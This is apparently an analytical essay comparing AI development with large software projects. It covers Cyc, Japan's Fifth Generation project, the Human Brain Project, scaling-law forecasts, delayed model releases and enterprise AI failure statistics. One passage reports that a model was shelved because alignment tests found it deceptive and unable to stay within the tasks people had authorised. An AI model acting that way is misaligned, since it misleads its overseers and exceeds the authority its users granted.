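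It would also be too slow to use. The original takes about 0.06 seconds to process one name and adjust the parameters. With 41 million times as many parameters, and a computer with enough memory to hold them, the same step might take a month. Companies train on trillions of words, so they need the million lines of code that make the arithmetic fast. Those lines are "just efficiency" in the sense that they don't change the algorithm, but they are nearly all of the programming.

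### Is the distinction between program and data unimportant?

Kassan gave no reason for treating program and data as the same thing, but there are some. A computer stores both as digits, and Turing wrote that mechanism and writing were "almost synonymous" for his purposes. Karpathy defended a similar view in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*. He called ordinary code Software 1.0 and argued that a network's parameters are also code, which an optimisation procedure writes. In his analogy, the training examples and the network's layout are the source code, and training compiles them into a finished program. He expected that general AI would "certainly be written in Software 2.0".

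So it is reasonable to call parameters code, but that doesn't mean a billion of them carry the same risk as a billion lines written by people. We can check this for GPT-3, which has 1.4 billion function points if each parameter counts as one line. To estimate its risk, we have to assume that Jones's trend continues well beyond his largest projects. If the odds of cancellation double with each tenfold increase in size, a project as large as GPT-3 has about a 3% chance of completion. If the odds instead multiply by 3.6, the chance is about 0.3%.

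Several companies have trained language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. At these failure rates, each finished model should have left between 33 and 380 abandoned ones, and people would have noticed so many expensive failures. Kassan's way of counting therefore gives the wrong answer in the one case where anyone can test it. Even if parameters are code, they aren't the kind of code that the failure statistics describe.

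A sceptic could say that the work has moved from the program to the data. *Software 2.0* partly supports this. Karpathy described teams splitting in two, with most people collecting and cleaning examples while a few programmers look after the training code. In the 2025 essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, Boyd Kane writes that FineWeb, a popular collection of web text for training, contains about 11.25 trillion words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take over 85,000 years. Turing had assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

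But a trillion words of data are much less trouble than a trillion lines of code. People had already written the text, and the same program can filter all of it, so doubling the amount mostly means running the filter for longer. A spelling mistake that could stop an ordinary program from running does hardly any harm in a web page used as data. Writing example conversations or labelling pictures by hand does cost more as the collection grows, but two people labelling different pictures need to agree on very little besides the instructions.

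### Setting all the parameters at once

Big software projects are usually thought to fail because many people have to coordinate parts that depend on one another. A network's parameters depend on one another more than the parts of most programs do, so at first sight training looks especially likely to fail.

The difference is that a single procedure sets them all. Karpathy explains it with a tiny example in which two parameters, a and b, produce the output

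L = a × b + a

With a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises the output by 0.004, because the effect of a is b + 1 = 4. The computer calculates this effect for every parameter, then adjusts each one slightly. If b is 5 after some training, the effect of a is 6, and the computer uses that value in its next adjustment. In a software company, the person responsible for b would have had to tell the person responsible for a about the change.

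The same applies to larger pieces. In Lanier's example, the team simulating a heart and the team simulating a lung had to agree on a protocol, and neither could change it alone. According to *Software 2.0*, engineers can connect two separately trained networks and train them together so that each adapts to the other. A network also has few kinds of parts to get right, because to a first approximation it repeats two operations, multiplying tables of numbers and replacing negative results with zero.

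Karpathy adds in the same essay that engineers can remove half of a network's channels, retrain it, and get a version that runs twice as fast and works a bit worse. This matters for whether people can build general AI in stages. A small language model does much of what a large one does, though less well, whereas a tenth of a simulated cortex might do nothing at all. GPT-2, at 1.6 billion parameters, was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 and could already write readable paragraphs. OpenAI could find out whether the smaller model worked before committing to the larger one.

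Training can fail in its own ways. Engineers have to choose how large each adjustment to the network should be, how that size should change during the run, and how to divide their computing budget between more parameters and more text, and the right choices depend on the size of the model. Karpathy says that a mistake in any of these choices can waste millions of dollars of computing, so teams run many smaller experiments before a full run. A bad choice affects the whole network at once, so programmers can't fix it by each repairing a separate part. This kind of failure is more like a failed experiment than a software project that became too complex to manage.

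### A short program can be hard to find

Kurzweil's argument about the genome supports Turing's idea that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little built-in mechanism. Kurzweil estimates that the brain's design would take fewer than 600,000 lines of code, which comes to about 4,600 function points. PyTorch's core is larger, so people should be able to write a child machine if it needs no more design than a child's brain does.

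Myers's objection that a brain gets much of its information later doesn't count against this, because a trained network also gets most of its content after the programmers have finished.

A more serious problem with the argument is that a program's length limits how long it takes to type, but not how long it takes to discover. Nervous systems took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Karpathy's 200-line script is a smaller example. At 40 characters a line, it contains about 64,000 binary digits, so one person working at Turing's pace of a thousand digits a day could have written it in about two months. But nobody in 1950 knew what to write. The script's network closely follows GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so finding the right 200 lines took nearly seventy years. Karpathy describes code that short as the result of a "decade-long obsession" with simplifying language models.

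The genome argument therefore counts against Kassan's figure of a thousand trillion lines, but it doesn't show that general AI is close. If a few more short ideas are missing, finding them could take one year or fifty. Jones's table doesn't help estimate that time, because it covers projects whose builders mostly knew what to write.

### The code around the model

The best argument for counting AI systems as software projects is that most of an AI system is ordinary software. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google made this argument in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), when companies mostly used learned models to make predictions inside larger products. They wrote that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest being "glue code" that moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. They also warned that changing any part of a machine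 learning system affects all the others. For example, if engineers alter one of a model's inputs, training can shift the importance of all the other inputs, so an improvement in one place can damage results somewhere else.

The proportions are even more lopsided now, if Karpathy's 200 lines are the machine learning and PyTorch is the rest. PyTorch also looks like a large software project in its number of contributors. An automated analysis of its code, *pytorch / pytorch*, found that 143 people contributed 549 changes in the 30 days to January 2022. Researchers study bugs in such code as they do in other software. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) covers the software that spreads the work over many chips, *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) covers the software that runs finished models, and *An Empirical Study of Issues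 in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) covers the routines that do the arithmetic on the chips. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025), a study of language-model libraries, cites a 2024 post about critical bugs that had affected "everyone's llm training".

An AI project can run late for the same reasons as a bank's software project, such as a fault in the data pipeline or two teams making incompatible changes. But the conventional software in an AI project is similar in size to other software projects, and much of it, such as PyTorch, existed before the project started.

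People also no longer write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's leadership estimates that the share is over 90% when scripts and experiments are included, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers still approving the code. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he hadn't written any code for more than two months, according to Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic,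 OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026).

These percentages are a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the share depends on whether one counts throwaway scripts, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a speed-up. The volume of code is a poor measure too. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company said this "almost certainly" overstated the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that a recent model had quadrupled their output, which Anthropic thinks is still a little high, according to The Decoder. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, used several economic models to estimate how much the code increases a researcher's total output. All of them gave a factor of more than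 two, assuming the new lines are as good as the old ones and no wordier.

That assumption is hard to rely on, because AI systems differ greatly in how many lines they use for the same job. For *XStack* (2026), AI agents rewrote whole machine-learning codebases to run on JAX instead of PyTorch. The researchers ran each rewrite beside the original and checked, for example, that both gave the same outputs from the same parameters. GPT-5.5 passed every check on 11 of 12 codebases. Among the rewrites that passed, those by Claude Opus 5 were about as long as the originals. Two versions of GPT-5.6 wrote fewer than 1,000 lines even when the original had 10,000. At 125 lines per function point, the same job would count as 80 function points or fewer than 8, depending on which model did it.

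AI agents can also build some of the underlying software from nothing. *VibeTensor* (2026) describes a system, generated entirely by agents, for training neural networks. The system's core has 63,543 lines of code, or about 500 function points, so it is much smaller than PyTorch. Its developers had to add a check to reduce failures in which the software loads correctly but doesn't work.

Jones published his table in 1995, when a project of 100,000 function points required hundreds of people to coordinate for years. If AI agents write most of the code, a project of that size may need far fewer people, and his failure rates could be too high. They could also be too low if people approve code faster than they can understand it. Nobody has a comparable table for projects that AI wrote.

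### Finishing on time with the wrong behaviour

Kassan's objection that a network has no specification to test against doesn't depend on size, and it applies to trained systems better than the rest of his argument does. *AI Is Not Software* explains that programmers of ordinary software choose test cases in advance, and that a program is incorrect if it fails any of them. The checks in *XStack* worked because the original program defined the right answer. A network has, in Kassan's words, "only the vague description" that it should learn a pattern.

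Karpathy's small 2026 script trains a model on a list of 32,000 names, then prints 20 names that he introduces as new ones the model made up. Most do look new, but "anna", "lara" and "anton" are ordinary first names, and the list almost certainly includes Anna. The code has no bug. Training finished in about a minute, as planned, and the measure of error fell from about 3.3 to 2.37. But that measure only rewards the model for predicting the letters of names on the list, so nothing in it discourages copying a whole name.

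Once somebody noticed this, a programmer could fix it with a line of ordinary code that rejects any name already on the list, but nobody can write rules for everything a chatbot should avoid. Kane explains that developers can get a model to meet narrow requirements they can test, such as speaking English, but don't know how to guarantee that it will never tell a user to commit a crime. Users also find abilities the developers didn't know about. Months after releasing some models, companies learned from strangers on the internet that the models were good at GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a photograph was taken.

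Kassan goes too far in claiming that a network cannot be fixed. *Software 2.0* gives the standard method: add more examples of the cases where the network fails and train it again. This often works, but it is less reliable than correcting a line of code. Kane notes that after retraining, developers only know that the bad behaviour has gone for the prompts they tried, and somebody may find another prompt that brings it back. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

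Software projects also deliver things that don't do what people wanted, as Flyvbjerg's benefit shortfalls and Standish's disappointed customers show. But the plan for an ordinary project describes the features, so someone can check whether they are there. A company planning a training run can set the number of parameters, the amount of text, the budget and the end date, but not what the model will be able to do, because, as Kane says, nobody knows how to make a new model reach a chosen score on a particular test. The company could meet every target in its plan and still not have general AI.

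## How have projects to build general AI fared against their plans?

Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built machines near the speed they had promised, about a year late, but many people still remember the project as a failure. Cyc, a large American programme to write human common sense into a computer, and the Human Brain Project, a large European programme to simulate a brain, also worked to public plans. The companies that train language models have left a patchier record because they seldom announce in advance what a model should be able to do or what it should cost.

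### The Fifth Generation project

By 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted the country's computer companies to do more than catch up with Western ones. It set up a committee to choose a more original goal, which took over a hundred meetings, according to researcher Koichi Furukawa's account in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993). The committee chose computers that reason from stored knowledge, using logic programming. In logic programming, people give the computer facts, such as "Yuki is Hana's mother", and rules, such as "a mother's mother is a grandmother", and the computer works out what follows, one logical inference at a time. The plan was to spend ten years building a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second.

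MITI started the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982 and created an institute called ICOT to run it. The project had no fixed ten-year budget. According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the researchers planned each of the three stages in detail at the end of the previous one, and funding depended on what they had achieved. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the final cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

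Nobody can calculate a cost overrun for the whole project, but a rough check is possible for the last stage. Tech Monitor reported that MITI would provide about $240 million between 1989 and 1992, or about ¥31 billion at Ishikawa's exchange rate of ¥130 to the dollar. Furukawa's figures for those years add up to ¥24.6 billion, a fifth less, although the stage took four years instead of three.

The project produced five models of parallel machine, one with 512 processors and another with 256, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, credits the machines with "about 1000" processors, which may be the total for all five models. Furukawa's forecasts imply that each processor made about 200,000 inferences a second, so the machine with 512 would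 have made

512 × 200,000 ≈ 102 million inferences a second

if it lost no speed in dividing up the work. That is just inside the range that the committee had set.

The researchers had to change an important part of the plan to get there. They started with Prolog, a logic programming language that tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first leads nowhere. Going back is hard to coordinate when hundreds of processors work at once. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that ICOT therefore designed a new language, KL1, which commits to the first rule that passes a test and never goes back. KL1 suited parallel machines better, but programmers lost Prolog's automatic search. Planning in stages let ICOT make this change without breaking a ten-year specification.

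Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist whose own language had influenced KL1, judged that ICOT had reached its technological goals. But he had hoped that by the end of the project the superiority of logic programming would be beyond doubt and companies would be selling products based on it, and neither had happened. He attributed this partly to ICOT developing its applications in an artificial setting instead of with people who needed them. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. Both men had worked with ICOT, so they may have been generous, but MITI's own committee came to a similar view. According to Uchida, it rated the results highly as research but thought they were too far from market needs for companies to sell them within a few years.

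ICOT's later work shows how uncompetitive the hardware was. Nearly all the project's software ran only on its special machines, so from 1993 a smaller team rewrote the KL1 system for ordinary computers. On a workstation from the American company DEC, the new version made 3.7 million inferences a second, about 18 times as many as one of the special processors. Fewer than 30 such workstations would have matched the 512-processor machine, again ignoring the overhead of sharing the work.

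The New York Times was harsher than the specialists. Its story of June 1992, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close" without meeting many of its ambitious goals. The newspaper and the specialists were partly judging the project against different goals. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, foreign reports had led people to expect machines that would translate languages and reason almost like humans, while ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, denied that it was an AI project at all. MITI was partly to blame for these expectations, though. Its plans for the last stage, as reported by Tech Monitor, included a machine that could interpret human speech. Furukawa's list of applications includes theorem proving, legal reasoning and circuit design, but not speech.

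The Fifth Generation project did better on its written targets than many IT projects. It failed because too few people wanted what it produced, even though it worked, as happened with Bangkok's Skytrain.

### Cyc

Cyc is a better example of an attempt at general AI. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 because he thought that AI programs failed on unfamiliar problems because they lacked common sense. He planned for his team to type in the facts and rules that every adult knows but encyclopaedias leave out, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat expected the work to get easier over time. People usually learn something new by comparing it with what they already know and noting the differences, so a program that knew enough could eventually learn by reading.

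Kassan's 2006 essay lists the targets Lenat set for Cyc. By 1994, Cyc would contain 30 to 50% of "consensus reality" and would be adding to its knowledge by reading and asking questions. By 2001, it would have knowledge of human breadth and depth. Kassan points out that the first target is hard to interpret because nobody knows how to measure consensus reality. Cyc missed the other two targets, which are clearer.

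Kassan is less reliable on what the project itself promised. The project published a "midterm report" in 1990, when it was six years old, and Kassan argues that the title implied completion by 1996. The abstract of that report, *CYC* (Lenat and Guha, 1990), describes the lessons of the first five years, looks ahead to the next five, and argues for how and why the project "might conclude" at the end of them. That points to about 1995, slightly earlier than Kassan's date, but as a possibility rather than a commitment.

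Kassan also says that the report described three possible outcomes by the end of the 1990s, and that even the best was only a foundation for true AI in 2015. He treats this as an embarrassing retreat, and it was one compared with Lenat's prediction for 2001. But Cyc's own researchers publicly gave this much more cautious forecast only six years into the work, so anyone judging Cyc by its documents should count that version of the plan too.

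Cyc fell short of even the cautious version of its plan. Ramanathan Guha, who wrote the midterm report with Lenat, left in 1994 and said the following year that people generally saw Cyc as a failed project. He thought typing in a lot of knowledge was an interesting idea, but Cyc's way of representing it seemed poor to him. In 2002 Cyc's website still quoted Lenat as saying that the team stood "on the threshold of success". MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was reaching the market, after so long that it had often seemed it never would.

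Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that the project took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to enter some 30 million facts and rules. That labor is about two thirds of what Turing estimated for writing an adult mind by hand, so Cyc is the closest thing to a real test of his slower method.

Cyc's main problem was that it never started learning for itself, however much people typed in. Its size was less of a problem, since Lenat's team kept adding to it for decades and eventually sold it. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* concludes that Cyc mostly highlighted the limits of AI based on handwritten symbols and rules. The project depended on a scientific hypothesis, so better project management probably wouldn't have saved it.

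### The Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram proposed almost exactly what Kassan had called impossible. According to The Wire Science, Markram said in a 2009 talk that his group would reverse-engineer the human brain within a decade by simulating its 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer. The European Union later promised the Human Brain Project, which he led, $1.3 billion (roughly €1 billion at the time).

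In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project, partly because they thought its aims were too narrow. A mediation committee backed many of their complaints, and in 2015 the project replaced its leadership. It then shifted towards building shared tools for neuroscientists, such as detailed brain atlases and a platform for running simulations, and finished in September 2023 after its planned ten years. The Wire Science writes that the project "crashed in 2015", but only Markram's leadership ended that year. Nature put the total spending at about €600 million.

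Nobody had simulated a human brain by then. In 2015 Markram and colleagues published a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has nearly 3 million times as many.

Kassan's forecast was right in this case. Many of Markram's critics shared Kassan's objection that scientists didn't yet know enough to simulate a whole brain. The project never got far enough to need a vast quantity of code, so that wasn't why it failed.

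### Good overruns and bad results

The measures that researchers use for IT projects give a strange picture of these three programmes.

| Programme | Planned length | Actual length | Cost compared with plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 10 years | 11 years | No overall budget | Working machines that companies didn't want |
| Cyc | About 10 years | Over 30 years | No published budget | A product, but not human-level knowledge |
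| Human Brain Project | 10 years | 10 years | About 40% under | Research tools, but no simulated brain |

The Human Brain Project finished on time and far under budget because its funders gave it less money and its new leaders gave it an easier goal. In a database of overruns, it would look very successful. The Fifth Generation project ran 10% over schedule, compared with 24% for the typical public-sector IT project in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's data. Only Cyc looks like a runaway project, and it cost less than half as much as the Fifth Generation project.

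The last column is the most relevant to forecasting general AI. All three programmes missed their most ambitious goal. But three famous cases can't provide a base rate, especially since writers often choose them because they disappointed. Each programme also committed early to one idea about how to make a machine intelligent, and that idea turned out to be wrong or premature.

### Predicting a training run

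Developers of language models can test part of their plan cheaply before they spend most of the money. They use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a network's error to its size or to the amount of data or computing used to train it.

This error is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the next word. If the network gave the correct word a probability of 1/4, the loss for that word is 2 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so at 1/8 the loss is 3 bits. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text that the network did not see in training.

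OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used a formula of this kind:

L = a × C^(−b) + c

where L is the loss and C is the amount of computing. The number c is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, because nobody can predict every word someone will write next. The developers train several small networks, find the values of a, b and c that best fit the results, and then put in the amount of computing they plan to use for the large network.

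Here is an invented example, in which the first three rows are small networks that a company has already trained.

| Computing | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| 100,000,000 | 2.19 (predicted) | 0.19 |

The three results fit a floor of 2, with the loss above that floor halving each time computing increases a hundredfold. The planned network uses 10,000 times as much computing as the largest of the small networks, so the loss above the floor would halve twice more, from 0.75 to 0.375 and then to about 0.19.

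Few software managers can forecast anything about a project from a pilot 10,000 times smaller, but OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from small networks that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any results from that run, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

Predicting the loss also helps a company stay within budget. The company knows roughly how many chips it will use, for how many weeks and at what price, and engineers can stop the run and look for the fault if the loss rises above the predicted curve. The cost of a single run may therefore be fairly predictable, but it is harder to predict how many runs the company will need. If it budgets $500 million for one run and needs a second because the first model is disappointing, it goes 100% over budget even though each run cost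 the expected amount.

A model can reach exactly the loss its developers predicted and still be disappointing. In the invented example, the loss falls from 2.75 to 2.19, so the typical probability the model gives the correct word rises from about 15% to 22%. Nobody could tell from those numbers whether the model can draft a contract or find a bug.

OpenAI did predict one useful ability. It forecast GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short programs, from networks with at most a thousandth of the computing. The forecast excluded the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Other abilities changed less regularly as models grew. In one test, a model judges whether somebody made a good decision, such as accepting a bet with favourable odds, when the result was bad. Larger models had been getting worse at this, apparently because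 they judged the decision by its result. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have given the wrong prediction.

Even an accurate prediction of a model's loss does not cover its safety or release date. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI spent much of the next seven months testing it and training it further to refuse dangerous requests, and released it in March 2023.

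### Models that came late or not at all

News reports and company announcements give some idea of how often other plans have slipped, or at least of how.

| Model | When its developer or partner expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | Later in 2024 | Anthropic never released a model with that name |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | About mid-2024 | Released in August 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | Meta had stopped testing it by July 2025 |
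| DeepSeek's R2 | May 2025 | Still unreleased in August 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | OpenAI shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had been working on GPT-5, under the name Orion, for more than 18 months. Microsoft, its main partner, had expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and each time the results fell short of its researchers' hopes. The researchers also found they were running out of good text, and OpenAI hired people to write new code and solve mathematics problems for the model to learn from. A six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone.

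In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would release Orion as GPT-4.5 and that GPT-5 would be a system combining several of its technologies. In April he postponed GPT-5 by a few months, partly because combining them smoothly had been harder than expected.

If work began in the middle of 2023 and Microsoft's expectation matched OpenAI's plan, the project should have taken about 12 months. GPT-4.5 came out after about 20 months, an overrun of 67%, and GPT-5 came out after about 26 months, an overrun of 117%. The first overrun is for the model that OpenAI originally set out to build, and the second is for the model released under the planned name. Neither figure is very reliable, because both rely on a partner's expectation rather than OpenAI's own schedule.

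The disappointing training runs were a research setback, because the company had done what it planned and the model still wasn't good enough. The April delay looks more like an ordinary software problem, in which components that work separately are hard to fit together.

Meta's Behemoth was a research setback too, as far as outsiders can tell. Meta announced in April 2025 that the model, with nearly two trillion parameters, was still training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that the company had moved the release from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify releasing it. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and that the company had stopped testing it after reorganising its AI teams.

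DeepSeek's delay is closer to the troubles of ordinary IT projects, such as the months a bank can lose when it moves its accounts to an unfamiliar system. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company had tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, after encouragement from the authorities, and had run into persistent technical problems. It switched to Nvidia chips for the training.

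In June 2024, Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku later that year. It released Haiku on time, but the next Opus model came out in May 2025 as part of the Claude 4 family. Anthropic never fully explained what happened to Claude 3.5 Opus. It may have abandoned a finished model, or it may have decided that another model was a better use of its chips, which would be ordinary product planning.

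In the most recent case, unlike the earlier ones, OpenAI stopped a model for safety reasons. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

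Astra illustrates the problem Kassan raised about testing. OpenAI had a finished, highly capable model and learned only by testing it that it behaved badly. A scaling law fitted to small networks would not have predicted this.

### Why nobody can calculate an overrun rate

AI companies rarely publish a budget or schedule for a model in advance, and the figures for actual costs are mostly secondhand. Communications of the ACM reports that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and that developers expected each next-generation model to cost over $1 billion, but neither figure comes with an original budget. Planned release dates usually become public through leaks or through remarks by executives who have an interest in sounding confident. The known delays are also a biased sample, because newspapers have little reason to report that a company released a model on its internal schedule.

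It isn't clear what to count as a project. Someone using Standish's categories could record GPT-6.1 Astra as a cancelled project and GPT-6.2 Astra as a success. Someone else could count both as a single attempt to release a new flagship model that autumn, delayed by a few weeks. The choice would change the cancellation rate a lot, even though OpenAI was progressing at the same speed either way.

For general AI, the second way of counting is probably more informative, because a company that drops a model keeps its chips, its training code and most of its data, and has learned something about what doesn't work. OpenAI shelved one Astra and released another about seven weeks later, whereas Cyc's team spent three decades on its first idea.

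## Do the failure rates of company AI projects bear on general AI?

The most often quoted failure rates for AI projects are about banks, retailers and other companies that try to use models built by others, for example by connecting a chatbot to their customer records. They aren't about OpenAI or its rivals. The usual figures are 30%, 42%, 80% and 95%, and each measures something different.

### Trials that companies drop

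The 80% failure rate is usually attributed to RAND, an American research institute. For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in 2024, researchers interviewed data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail, which couldn't show how often they fail. According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, the researchers spoke to 65 people and took the 80% from other research.

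ITPro adds that 80% is twice the failure rate of other technology projects. That would put the others at 40%, but Standish's recent results show that about 19% of projects failed and about 70% fell short in some way. The comparison means little unless both rates are based on the same definition of failure.

The interviews are more useful for explaining why projects fail. Leaders often misunderstood or failed to explain the problem they wanted solved. For example, they might ask for a program that sets a product's price when they needed the price with the highest profit margin. Other projects lacked good data or suitable computing systems, or attempted something AI couldn't yet do. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* cautions that most interviewees were engineers who weren't managers, so they may have blamed their bosses too much.

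The 30% figure is a forecast. APMdigest's *Gartner* reports that the research firm Gartner predicted companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects by the end of 2025 after a proof of concept, a small trial to see whether an idea works. Generative AI means models that produce text, images or code.

The 42% figure comes from a survey reported in *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) by S&P Global, a financial information company. S&P Global asked about a thousand professionals what percentage of its AI trials their organisation abandoned before putting them to use. The average answer was 46%, and 42% of companies had abandoned most of their trials, up from 17% a year earlier.

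An average across companies can differ from the share of all trials that fail. Suppose one company runs two trials and drops both, while another runs 98 and drops 10. The average company dropped 55% of its trials, but together they dropped only 12 out of 100. The rise from 17% to 42% could also exaggerate the change, because a company that goes from dropping 45% of its trials to 55% starts to count as abandoning "most" of them.

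The survey is older than many articles suggest. CIO Dive (2025) presented the 42% as a result for "this year", but S&P Global collected the answers in October and November 2024 and the earlier answers in late 2023.

Dropping a trial can also be a good decision, since a trial is meant to find out cheaply whether something is worth doing. While companies were dropping more trials, the share with generative AI in use rose from 41% to 60%, well above the 47% they had predicted a year earlier. S&P Global attributes the failures to haste, though companies that considered speed when choosing projects didn't have noticeably different failure rates.

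Newer surveys haven't produced a better failure rate. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. But that is a share of firms, which can be high even if each firm abandoned only a few of its projects for this reason. A Deloitte survey of 3,235 people in August and September 2025 found that 37% of organisations used AI only at a surface level, with little or no change to how they worked. *The Failed Experimenter Recovery Playbook* calls these organisations "failed experimenters", but a company can get some benefit from a chatbot without reorganising around it.

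### Where does 95% come from?

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, wrote that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" from generative AI. They belong to Project NANDA at MIT, and they drew on interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from conferences and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. The closest thing to a source for the 95% is a chart with these numbers:

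| Share of organisations | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% seems to be every organisation that didn't successfully implement a custom tool, including the 40% that never investigated one and another 40% that investigated but didn't run a pilot. The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes a similar objection in *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?* (2025), and calculates a success rate of 8.3% (5 ÷ 60) among organisations that investigated a tool. Among those that ran a pilot, the rate was 25% (5 ÷ 20).

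A custom tool counted as successful only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit. A tool that helped a little counted as a failure, as did one that nobody used. The headline result also leaves out chatbots, which 40% of organisations had successfully implemented, because Challapally and colleagues think chatbots mostly help individuals rather than raise profits.

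The sample is also small. If the chart uses all 52 organisations from the interviews, 5% is about three of them. The sample wasn't random, and even if it had been, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%.

*The GenAI Divide* also reports that tools built with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the chart, because no mix of those rates could be as low as 25%. Deployment may be an easier standard than success, but a table a few lines later labels almost the same numbers as shares of all deployments, which would mean they aren't the rates at which each kind of tool reached deployment. Shares and rates are also easy to confuse in Standish's two tables of project sizes.

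Wharton professor Kevin Werbach read the report repeatedly and couldn't find the basis for the 95% figure, according to Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*. He asked its authors to release the data or retract the report. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) agrees that the chart doesn't support the number. But Werbach warned, in a post copied in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, that the flaws in a study reporting failure don't show that AI projects are succeeding.

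Zava blames headline writers for turning the report into "95% of AI pilots fail". Challapally and colleagues deserve some of the blame, since they wrote that just 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value" and referred to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". They also had an interest in concluding that companies need AI agents that remember and learn, since NANDA develops infrastructure for such agents.

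Zava contrasts the 95% figure with a survey from the same year by Wharton-affiliated researchers, in which about three quarters of business leaders reported positive returns from AI. Both results rely on what people said about their own companies, and a leader could report a positive return without being able to find it in the company's accounts.

### Do ordinary IT projects fail as often?

Goedecke argues that even a 95% failure rate for AI projects wouldn't be unusual, because about 95% of hard IT projects fail. People don't conclude that databases are hype when a database project fails, and he thinks they shouldn't conclude that about AI either.

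The question is worth asking, but his figures for ordinary IT are weak. The 98% failure rate he cites for large, complex projects in Standish's 2015 report includes "challenged" projects, and only 56% failed outright.

He also gives 61% as the overall failure rate in that report. The share of projects that weren't successful in 2015 was 64% under the old definition and 71% under the new one. The 61% fits Standish's results for 2012, and it is also the 2015 success rate for small projects, so he may have used the wrong number.

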